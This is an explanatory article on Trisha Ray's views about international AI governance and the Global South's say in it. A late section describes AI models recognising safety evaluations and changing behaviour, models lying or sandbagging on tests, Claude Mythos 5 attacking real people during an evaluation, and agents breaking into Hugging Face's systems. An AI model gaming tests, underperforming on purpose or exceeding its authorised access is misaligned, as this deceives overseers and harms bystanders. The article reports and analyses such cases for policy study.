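# Trisha Ray on global AI governance and the participation of the Global South

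## Who is Trisha Ray, and where are international rules for AI made?

Trisha Ray is a technology policy researcher who writes about how governments and companies set rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and how much say developing countries have in them. She works at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and spent the earlier part of her career in India. She often writes about the Global South, meaning the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The term is more a political label than an economic category, and the countries it covers want different things from AI.

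Ray came to Washington from the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. She was a junior fellow in its Cyber Initiative when she published *Formulating AI norms* (2019), an early paper on AI principles. By April 2021, when she spoke at an online session transcribed in Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), she was an associate fellow and co-chair of CyFy, ORF's flagship technology conference. She later chaired CyFy and became deputy director of ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. Her work there covered AI, data protection, cybersecurity and semiconductors, according to Atlantic Council's *Trisha Ray*, a staff biography. By November 2023 she had moved to the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center, where she is associate director and resident fellow. She also belongs to the Information Accessibility Working Group of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science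 and culture. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Trisha Ray*, another biography, lists her current interests as the safe scaling of AI across jurisdictions and "sovereign AI", meaning models, data or computing that a country controls itself without depending on foreign suppliers.

Governments discuss AI rules in many forums, including the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. The most relevant to Ray's arguments are the Global Partnership on AI, several United Nations bodies, and the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. None of them can bind a government or a company.

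### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a body of governments and experts that supports responsible AI. It grew out of the G7 summits of 2018 and 2019, and 15 members launched it in June 2020: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and Mexico were the only large developing economies among them. China did not join. The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group*, a news report from the day India joined, described the group in its headline as a counter to China.

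The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had grown to 29 members, with Brazil and Argentina among the additions, when the Observer Research Foundation described it in *India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI*. Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023) summarises Alan Paic's account of how the partnership worked, which he gave at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. A council of ministers met once a year, and a smaller executive council met three times a year. A steering committee and a group of experts from inside and outside government worked below them.

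According to Digital India's government page *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, India ran for the chair as one of the biggest economies in the Global South. The date it took over is a little unclear. The Observer Research Foundation dates India's chairmanship to November 2022, but Paic still named Japan as lead chair in 2023, with India to follow. India probably won the post in 2022 and became lead chair later.

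The larger change came in 2024, when members meeting in New Delhi agreed to merge GPAI with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that includes a few emerging economies, such as Mexico. GPAI (2024) put the combined membership at 44 countries on six continents. The OECD had 38 members that year, so only six of the 44 came from outside it. The partnership said it wanted more developing and emerging economies to join, provided they commit to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles from 2019. A poorer country that joins now is therefore committing to principles it most likely did not help draft.

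At the same meeting, the members elected Serbia as lead chair for 2024–25, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2024). GPAI has kept growing since. OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is a poor country, and described GPAI as a place where countries meet "on equal footing".

### The United Nations bodies

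The UN has a far wider membership than GPAI, but it built its AI institutions later. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an expert group in 2020 and convened it, as the High-level Advisory Body on AI, on 26 October 2023 for 12 months. According to the UN, it chose the body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity and did not represent their countries.

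The UN advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report reflected a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. It recommended that governments create seven things: an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for building skills and capacity, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office inside the UN secretariat.

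UN members committed to two of those seven, a scientific panel and a dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, drawn from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, a writer at the UN's information centre in Washington. The consensus of 2025 ended when the members were appointed. Euronews (2026) reported that 117 countries, including China, Russia and European states, voted for the panel, while the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Only two countries opposed the panel, but one was the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have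 their headquarters.

The panel assesses scientific evidence and leaves decisions to governments. It has worked quickly by UN standards, though its influence is not yet clear. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covered seven fields, from the state of AI science to economics, security and human rights. On 21 September 2026, it issued its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

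The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart. All governments can attend, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups, to compare policies and discuss cooperation. On the event's official site, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the United Nations promises that governance will reflect the priorities of all nations, "not just the most technologically advanced". The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Most of the world's governments came, though counts of the attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, gives more than 4,200 participants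 from nearly 170 states.

They produced a summary by the co-chairs, which listed four areas of "emerging convergence". One, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, was that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Another was that countries need their own capacity, not just access to AI tools.

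The three scholars at EJIL: Talk! read the governments' statements and found less agreement than that. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly tied AI governance to human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The split did not follow wealth, since Uruguay took the same approach as the EU, while Japan, like the developing countries' bloc, left human rights out. The scholars thought universal access to the technology was the only recurring theme likely to lead to real commitments.

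The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. It does not replace GPAI, the G7 or any other forum.

### The AI summits

The summits are intergovernmental meetings that a different country hosts each time. Company executives and researchers also attend.

| Date | Host | Official name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit |
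| February 2025 | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | India AI Impact Summit |
| 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | AI Summit |

Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026) list the summits leading up to New Delhi in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. All three wrote for ORF, Ray's former employer. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*, Switzerland announced during the New Delhi meeting that it would host a summit too, and presented Geneva as a lasting "anchor" for AI governance.

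### What these bodies can and cannot require

Binding rules on AI have mostly come from national governments and the European Union. GPAI's members commit to principles but face no penalty for breaking them. The Scientific Panel publishes assessments, the Dialogue ends in a summary, and the summits end in declarations that governments can sign or decline to sign. The General Assembly can create a panel, but its resolutions are otherwise recommendations to member states. Its first resolution on AI, in 2024, had 125 co-sponsors and passed by consensus but had no immediate binding effect, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi. A companion resolution that year, on helping countries build AI capacity, had more than 140 co-sponsors.

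Ray's 2019 paper helps explain why people put effort into such bodies. It distinguishes legality, where a state can punish violations, from ethicality, which rests on voluntary practice. By that distinction, everything GPAI, the UN bodies and the summits have produced so far is voluntary. But voluntary principles can become established norms. Drawing on research about how norms spread, Ray described how a principle's promoters win over a critical mass of influential actors, who then pass it on. For this to work, she wrote, both the principle and the consequences of ignoring it have to be clear. She expected a norm to die early if powerful states and companies endorsed the principle and then acted against it.

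If that is right, it matters a good deal who first frames the principles. Ray calls this agenda-setting power, the ability to decide which questions a forum discusses and on what terms, and a country can have a seat in Geneva without having that power.

Governments also disagree about which forum should lead. According to Digital Watch, Brazil told the leaders' session in New Delhi that only the UN could provide an inclusive structure geared to development. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke treats the Dialogue as a test of whether the UN system can deliver legitimate oversight at all, and warns that failure could make countries' rules diverge faster. That worry is fair, since the United States voted against the panel.

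### How much Ray has written about each

Ray has written far more about the summits than about the other bodies. After the Bletchley Park summit, she and the computer scientist Wendy Hall published *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Three more of her articles are about the New Delhi summit. She wrote the first two alone. The November 2025 article is on safety and is listed in *Trisha Ray* by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab. The January 2026 article is on India's AI talent. She wrote the third, from February 2026, with Keyzom Ngodup Massally and Shalini Kapoor, according to DFRLab.

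Ray mentions GPAI only in passing, as one of India's many partnerships. Her only mention of the UN advisory body is a clause in the Bletchley article, which notes the body's launch and discloses that one of the article's two authors was a member. Responsible AI UK's *AI risks left unchecked expert warns ahead of UN report* confirms that this was Hall, the body's only British member. Ray's known writings do not assess GPAI, the advisory body, the Scientific Panel or the Dialogue.

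Her early Indian publications do not fill the gap because the 2019 paper and a blog post on military AI, *India Must Take the Lead in the AI Norms Race*, both predate GPAI's launch. At the 2021 Carnegie Council session, she discussed the design of "many international multi-stakeholder forums" without naming any. In 2026 she turned mostly to what individual countries do for themselves. DFRLab lists her May report on the United Arab Emirates, written with Ryan Pan and Raul Brens Jr., and her July report on India, which she wrote alone.

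## Why does Ray think poorer countries have too little say over AI?

In her 2019 paper, Ray argued that companies and powerful states were writing AI principles to suit themselves. The paper is about norms in general and mentions the Global South only occasionally, so applying its argument to poorer countries requires some inference. At the Carnegie Council session in April 2021, she spoke specifically about poorer countries and what keeps them from shaping either the technology or the rules.

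### Writing norms as a race

By 2019, most governments, companies and campaign groups that had published AI principles endorsed ethics, transparency, fairness and explainability (being able to give reasons for what a system does). Ray argued that, despite this shared vocabulary, each was seeking a first-mover advantage, because whoever's principles spread first could steer the technology towards their own interests. Some wanted to win back customers' trust, while others wanted to control a powerful tool or make sure that AI did not leave certain groups behind.

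She also thought the rules for AI were being written late. She compared AI norms to zoning rules introduced after construction of a house has begun, rather than to the house's foundations, as people often did. If she is right, a country that joins the discussion late has to work around technology and principles that others have already chosen.

Ray offered little direct evidence that moving first on AI governance brings an advantage. The best support came later, when the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) required new members to commit to the OECD's 2019 principles.

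### Why companies should not lead

Ray's main example in her criticism of companies is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced in March 2019 to guide its AI development. The council had eight members from four countries, but Google expected them to advise on products used worldwide. Within days, one member had resigned on Twitter. About 3,000 employees signed a petition to remove another, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, over the foundation's positions on immigration and LGBTQ+ people. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

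In Ray's view, companies write ethical principles to regain trust, but the lack of trust keeps the people they need from working with them. She cited a 2017 survey in which only 13 percent of registered American voters trusted Google and 10 percent trusted Facebook. In a 2018 Indian survey, 56.6 percent of respondents did not trust social media platforms to protect their data.

She also drew on "bounded ethicality", the idea from psychology that people make ethical decisions within the limits of their own surroundings. When Facebook introduced advertising based on user data in 2009, she wrote, no one could have predicted its use to influence the 2016 American election. She therefore wanted companies to pay more attention to how they reach decisions and less to promising good outcomes.

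The Google episode is better evidence of distrust than of geographical bias. In Ray's account, nobody resigned or protested over the fact that the members came from only four countries, and no group of eight could represent Google's users anyway. But Google's own employees helped bring down the council in about a week, while users in Dhaka or Lagos had no comparable way to make the company change course.

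### Principles that governments do not keep

Ray did not trust governments much more than companies to keep to their principles, and she did not spare Asian ones.

China was her starkest case. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Chinese science ministry supports, pledged in its published principles to serve all of humanity, while the government was using surveillance to suppress the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. Ray pointed out that Chinese officials saw no contradiction, since they defended the surveillance in terms of "ethnic harmony". The Beijing principles left out military and police uses, so officials could endorse them without changing either.

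In its 2017 draft guidelines, Japan promised privacy and accountability. A year earlier, its Supreme Court had dismissed a case against the Tokyo police's mass surveillance of Muslims. The police had obtained personal and financial data on more than 70,000 residents without their consent. India promised "Responsible AI" in its national AI strategy when it had no robust data protection law. Indian airports were already testing DigiYatra, which uses facial recognition to let passengers through and checks them against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme. Ray found little clarity on how a passenger could truly opt out.

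These cases vary in strength. The Japanese surveillance came before the guidelines, and Ray does not say that the police used AI. In India, the problem was more the lack of a law than a broken promise. Still, the cases complicate any simple argument for giving developing countries more say, because Indian passengers would not necessarily be better protected if their government had more influence over international principles.

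### The same tool in Hyderabad and London

Ray also argued that no single rule can cover every use of an AI tool such as facial recognition. In July 2019, Hyderabad's airport began testing DigiYatra, a facial recognition system, with volunteers on some domestic routes. The same month, a University of Essex report questioned the accuracy, legality and ethics of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. Both systems can misidentify people, but Ray wrote that the passenger in Hyderabad faces a delay, while the police in London may arrest an innocent person or single people out by race.

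She proposed instead asking the same questions about each use. Could it benefit everyone equally, or would it harm some groups far more than others? Are the rewards worth the risks, and if so, which norms would reduce the risks?

The comparison gives little evidence about whether India needs different rules from Britain. It covers only the harm from mistakes, but an airport system that recognises every face correctly still collects biometric data, a worry Ray raised about DigiYatra elsewhere in the paper. It also compares an airport with a police force, and police in Hyderabad could make the same wrongful arrests with the same technology. Her example therefore shows that it matters how the technology is used.

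Her defence of deliberate bias is a better argument for local judgement. Amazon trained a recruitment system on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the system learned to mark down terms associated with women. Amazon tried to correct this and eventually scrapped the project. Ray doubted that removing the bias would have been enough. A system that looked only at work experience might still reject an accomplished woman who had taken a year off to care for a newborn. She concluded that some algorithms should deliberately favour people whom society has held back. Those people differ from country to country, so no one can identify them from a general principle of "fairness" written in California or Brussels.

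Eileen Donahoe, who directed Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator, was more optimistic about shared rules. On a Carnegie Council panel with Ray in 2021, she argued that nobody needed to invent new principles, because human rights are already part of international law. Countries negotiated them after the Second World War, and they cover many of the harms people fear from AI, including loss of privacy, opaque decisions that can violate the right to due process, and surveillance that can threaten freedom of assembly. For people who don't share in AI's economic gains, Donahoe pointed to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

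Ray's and Donahoe's positions are mostly compatible, because Donahoe was proposing a common standard and Ray had objected to a single regulation. The two did not debate each other, but Ray described the danger in London as a possible violation of civil and human rights, which is the kind of analysis Donahoe wanted. A government could apply the same right to privacy to an airport gate and a police camera and write quite different rules for each. Donahoe conceded that a lot of work remained on how to apply the rights to AI.

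Ray's doubts about enforcement are harder for Donahoe to answer. Governments that accept human rights in principle still violate them, and not all of them want to base AI governance on human rights. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, the main bloc of developing countries left human rights out of its statement.

### Four barriers for poorer countries

In her short talk at the Carnegie Council session, Ray discussed how the laws, culture and language of large technology companies' home countries shape AI everywhere else.

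She began with the problem of access to data. Companies from a handful of countries dominate the market, so many governments and local entrepreneurs in low- and middle-income countries cannot get data about their own citizens to build AI applications. Small countries are in the worst position because they may lack the leverage to press a foreign company, or the institutions to pass and enforce a data law. Cordel Green, who headed Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, agreed that real inclusion requires fair access to data. He suggested making data freely available to all, like air, and admitted that some people would find the idea preposterous.

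Ray then criticised the companies' diversity efforts, which she said often do not reach every programme and level of seniority. By diversity she also meant a mix of nationalities and academic disciplines. Without it, few people at headquarters examine how a policy will work in a society with different politics or a different economy. This criticism goes further than her complaint about Google's council because it applies to the staff who make decisions every day, not just to a panel of outside advisers.

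She next argued that international forums claim to be open to all, but their design gives the most agenda-setting power to whoever has the most resources. Delegates need to work in the language of the proceedings and have the money and infrastructure to keep attending. The cost of attending regularly is probably the larger obstacle. A small ministry can send someone to one summit, but it will struggle to send the same specialist to every preparatory meeting, where officials often settle the agenda before ministers arrive.

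The last reason she gave was what she called cultural erasure. English dominates the internet, and companies choose which other languages deserve investment. Languages that are hard to digitise fall behind, and their speakers play a smaller part in developing AI.

Her example was her mother tongue, Bengali. She described it as one of the five most spoken languages in the world, but its script is notoriously hard to digitise, and universities had been working on it for some twenty years. Its huge number of speakers had not brought quick progress. She said the progress so far had come from the people the problem affected most. She was answering a question about good practice from the moderator, Nanjira Sambuli, so she meant the example partly as encouragement. She also mentioned audits of multilingual datasets, which had found that some African languages fared badly. Local groups could use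 such findings to decide where to start.

Ray gave no figures for any of the four barriers. She was also speaking before ChatGPT existed, and AI systems have surely become better at Bengali since. Her point about who decides which languages get investment is less outdated.

### Does counting members measure influence?

The UN advisory body later published the kind of numbers Ray lacked. Its 2024 report covered seven AI initiatives from outside the UN system: the OECD and G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and statements from GPAI, the G7, and the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. Seven countries were party to all of them, 118 to none, and 68 to some. Of those 68, 44 had joined only one or two.

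| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Party to none of the seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The regional gap is very large and supports Ray's view, but the headline numbers depend a lot on which initiatives were counted. The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7, and one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which almost guaranteed that result. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. If it had included the resolutions, hardly any country would have scored zero.

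Membership is a poor measure of influence. The United States was party to all seven initiatives. Yet Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026, said there that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Much of American influence comes from companies based in the country and would survive withdrawal from all seven. A small state, meanwhile, can sign a summit declaration without having written any of it. On the 2021 panel, Sambuli made a similar distinction about young people, whom organisers often invite to attend but exclude from decisions.

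So a score of zero is decent evidence of exclusion, but a score of two or three is little evidence either way. The count also stops in 2024, and all 118 countries can now attend the UN's Global Dialogue, which removes the formal barrier but not the ones Ray described. To test her argument properly, someone would have to record who proposes the text, who chairs the drafting and which delegations can afford to keep attending.

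### Self-regulation and the White House accord

Ray returned to the subject of corporate self-regulation in October 2026, after President Donald Trump signed an accord with the leaders of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the text allows for these steps to become law "over time".

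The one-page accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding".

Ray (2026) argues in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* that the accord will work only if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it up. This fits her 2019 view that a norm needs clear consequences for those who break it, which the accord plainly lacks. Her position on companies may have softened a little. In 2019 she called them unsuitable to lead in setting principles, but she now allows that self-regulation could work with state backing.

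Other analysts in Washington disagreed about how much was missing from the framework. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, took a view closer to Ray's. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he wrote that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require work with the government. Londono (2026) was the most favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* called the framework a positive step in many ways but noted that it left other questions open.

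The weekend after the signing, the White House launched an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the task force is meant to secure American leadership in AI and protect the interests of the American people. Creating it does not by itself provide the binding enforcement Ray asked for.

Federal oversight would do little about the problem Ray raised in 2021. The US government and six companies agreed on terms for products that people use across the world, and no other country signed. If Congress made the whole accord law, American regulators would gain power over the companies, but regulators in Bangladesh or Kenya would still have to rely on the American regulators.

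## What does Ray want from the AI summits, and where does safety fit?

Ray has been more hopeful about the AI summits than about company promises. In *At the Paris AI Action Summit, the Global South rises* (2025), which the Atlantic Council published two days after the third summit ended in Paris, she described developing countries as "architects" of the emerging AI order. She was warier in her preview of the next summit, in New Delhi, which the Atlantic Council published in late 2025. She liked India's focus on practical benefits but worried that the summit would treat AI safety as one topic among seven. AI safety means work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

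### Paris and the power of the host

More than 150 officials, executives and academics attended the Bletchley Park summit. More than two dozen countries warned there that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to meet again. The process also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In her Paris article, Ray reports criticism that the Global South's representation at Bletchley was symbolic at best. She does not say who made the criticism, but she credits the French with trying to answer it.

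Her evidence is mostly about who took part. France invited 90 countries and made India co-chair. Ray counts 60 signatories to the final statement, including the African Union, while ORF America's *Paris AI Action Summit* counts 61. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. President Emmanuel Macron announced Current AI, a $400 million platform for AI in the public interest. It had backers in ten countries, half of them in Africa, Asia or Latin America, and the goal was to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

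Ray concluded that the host's commitment, resources and priorities determine what a summit achieves and how far its guests support the result. She is largely right about the agenda, since the official theme changed from "safety" in Britain to "action" in France and "impact" in India. Her claim about support is weaker, because France could not get two of its closest allies to sign the summit's statement.

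Ray's claim that hosting brings agenda-setting power also implies that most poorer countries will wait a long time for that power. Four of the five hosts chosen so far are rich countries, and the fifth is India, which has far more money and diplomatic influence than Bangladesh or Kenya.

### Do more signatures mean more influence?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than twenty countries affirmed the role of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models, and India took part in the ministerial statement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Japan, South Korea and Canada committed to building institutes. But only ten countries and the EU signed the separate statement that created a network of institutes. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) lists the ten, and all of them are rich. India endorsed the general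 idea but was not part of the smaller group that organised the technical work.

Critics often call this a Western-centred safety agenda, although the network also included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The disagreement is partly about membership and partly about which harms deserve attention. Jimena Viveros, a Mexican member of the UN advisory body, raised the second point on a panel with Ray in November 2025. She said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a well-educated adult across many kinds of thinking, might be a topic in New York, but parts of Mexico and India may not even have electricity. Viveros still took safety seriously and wanted binding global limits on AI, but she gave more weight to everyday risks such as disinformation than to human extinction.

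The Paris summit had a broader guest list, but several people doubted that the summit shifted much power. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute and attended as delegates, argued in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that companies and the governments courting them were setting the terms of the AI race in private, outside the summit. *AI Action Summit*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, called the declaration vague and unenforceable and said it made no real commitment to the Global South. A contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought the summit had missed a chance to address the inequalities that AI worsens.

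Ray does not identify anything in the Paris statement that India or another developing country put there, so calling them "architects" goes beyond the evidence. India's co-chairmanship is better evidence of influence than the number of signatures, because a co-chair can help set the agenda. Current AI may prove even better evidence if its backers in Kenya or Chile get a real say in how its money is spent.

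### Why India chose "impact"

In her New Delhi preview, Ray explained "impact" as an attempt to turn broad agreement into practical results, the stage at which many international initiatives fail. This focus also suited countries that lack the money to lead in AI. She quoted S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, as saying that this wave of technology was probably the Global South's last chance to grow rich before it grows old.

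India organised the summit around seven themes, which it called "chakras". Ray named five of them: human capital, social empowerment, inclusive growth, innovation and research, and safe and trusted AI. She saw most of them as problems that countries have to solve together. She also thought India wanted to establish that developing countries need fair access to AI infrastructure before they can take part meaningfully.

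The plans reflected what Ray calls India's "techno-legal" approach, which builds rules into technical systems instead of relying only on regulators to enforce them later. India developed this approach through its digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as identity and payments, that public and private services run on. India's framework for personal data, for example, proposed "consent managers", institutions that would let people control who can use their data.

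Building a rule into a system works best when a computer can check the rule. Software can check whether someone agreed to share a bank record, but it cannot easily check whether advice to a farmer accurately conveys how uncertain it is. A built-in rule may also be unfair, as Ray's earlier doubts about facial recognition at Indian airports suggest.

### Safety as a condition of development

Ray wanted India to keep the development focus and to discuss safety beyond its own session. She argued that the other themes cannot succeed without safety.

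Ray gives the example of an AI system that advises smallholder farmers on pests and on which crops to plant. Developers may train it to minimize errors, which is different from minimizing harm. She wrote that for a farmer with one small field, a confident but wrong forecast could do more damage than a tentative but correct one.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Forecaster A sounds certain every season. Forecaster B hedges, for instance by advising the farmer to plant part of the field with a hardier crop.

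| Over ten seasons | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong forecasts | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of each wrong forecast | 100 | 20 |
| Total cost of wrong forecasts | 100 | 40 |

A is right 90 percent of the time and B 80 percent, but B does less than half as much harm. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose A.

Hedging usually costs something in good seasons too, because the hardier crop may earn less. If it cost more than 7.5 in each of the eight seasons B gets right, B would cost the farmer more overall. Even then, a poor family might prefer B, since a single loss of 100 could force it to sell land. To set up the system properly, its developers would have to learn how different losses would affect the people taking the advice. This kind of safety work depends on local knowledge, so countries like India have as much reason to lead it as Britain does.

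### Why do AI models notice tests?

Ray's other argument for urgency is that dangerous models might get past national safety tests by detecting an evaluation and changing their behaviour. The October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report found that some AI systems may be able to do this, and the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* also lists it among the key findings. Ray attributed the behaviour to goal preservation, a system's tendency to maintain its objectives, and self-preservation, its tendency to avoid shutdown or replacement.

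The sentence she quoted from the report gives no cause, and her explanation combines two different abilities. A model can recognise a test because tests look different from ordinary use. It might then behave differently to preserve a goal, or because training rewarded good behaviour in test-like situations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, also separates the two abilities and links models' growing ability to recognise tests to their general capabilities.

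Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, mostly supports the simpler explanation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. They also asked the three Claude models, made by Anthropic, to distinguish test transcripts from records of the institute's own coding work. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62 percent of the time and most did worse than guessing. But the models could pick out the sabotage scenarios, and their written reasoning often cited the high stakes.

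One result gives Ray some support. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 was generally more suspicious when the research might lead to its replacement. This suspicion could be a sign of self-preservation, but a tester would also invent this kind of situation.

Models probably recognize, or at least suspect, tests more often than they used to. In the study by Souly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 13 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test. The tests differed, so the figures do not measure a trend precisely.

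A model that suspects a test can also be wrong. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Ray feared that a model would behave well because it had noticed a test, but Mythos 5 behaved badly while wrongly treating real people as part of one.

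Ray's explanation is too simple, but she is right that a government cannot take a good test result at face value. The problem may be worse for a new institute in a poorer country, because AISI had the Claude models' full written reasoning and its own records of real use. Testers without either would struggle to build realistic tests or to spot signs of doubt in a model's reasoning about whether a test was real.

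### From "very far" to "within reach"

Between 2022 and 2025, Ray came to see AGI as much closer. In an interview recorded on 1 September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, she said that humanity was very far from any form of AGI (Forum 2000, *Technology*, 2022). On the panel with Viveros in November 2025, she said that everyone agreed it was "within reach" and put the timeframe at three to five years (Carnegie Council, *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI*, 2025).

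She overstated the agreement, even among the people in the room. The moderator, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University, called AGI very controversial, and Michael Breen of Anthropic said nobody knew exactly how things would go. But Ray was right to change her mind. By December 2026, AISI was describing AI agents that work through long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. Her three-to-five-year window runs from late 2028 to late 2030, and progress since the panel has made it look much more plausible than her 2022 view.

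The change also made her safety argument more important. She told the panel that AGI could be at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons and that researchers had not solved basic problems with existing models, which can lie or deliberately underperform on tests. If many countries build their own AGI, she warned, the systems could have different biases and follow human values to very different degrees. She therefore called safety essential to sovereign AI, whereas some people see safety as a rich country's concern.

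### India's AI Safety Institute

Ray noticed that India's AI Safety Institute was missing from the summit agenda. She still expected some of the 13 safety projects backed by IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, to appear there. One of them, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, was on "machine unlearning", which means trying to remove the effects of faulty or harmful training data from a model without retraining the whole model.

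She dates the institute's launch to March 2024, which is almost certainly wrong. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment was still discussing whether India might create one. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced it on 30 January 2025, according to India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. The next day, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) said the institute "will be set up" as a hub linked to universities and companies. Ray may have been thinking of the wider IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024.

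The mistake barely weakens her argument, though it makes the institute's absence look slightly worse than it was. The institute was less than a year old when she wrote. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described it mainly as a network developing tools and frameworks.

### What New Delhi produced

Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* gives 600,000 recorded participants for the summit, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

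When the summit closed, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the EU, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 within days, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That total is about 50% higher than in Paris.

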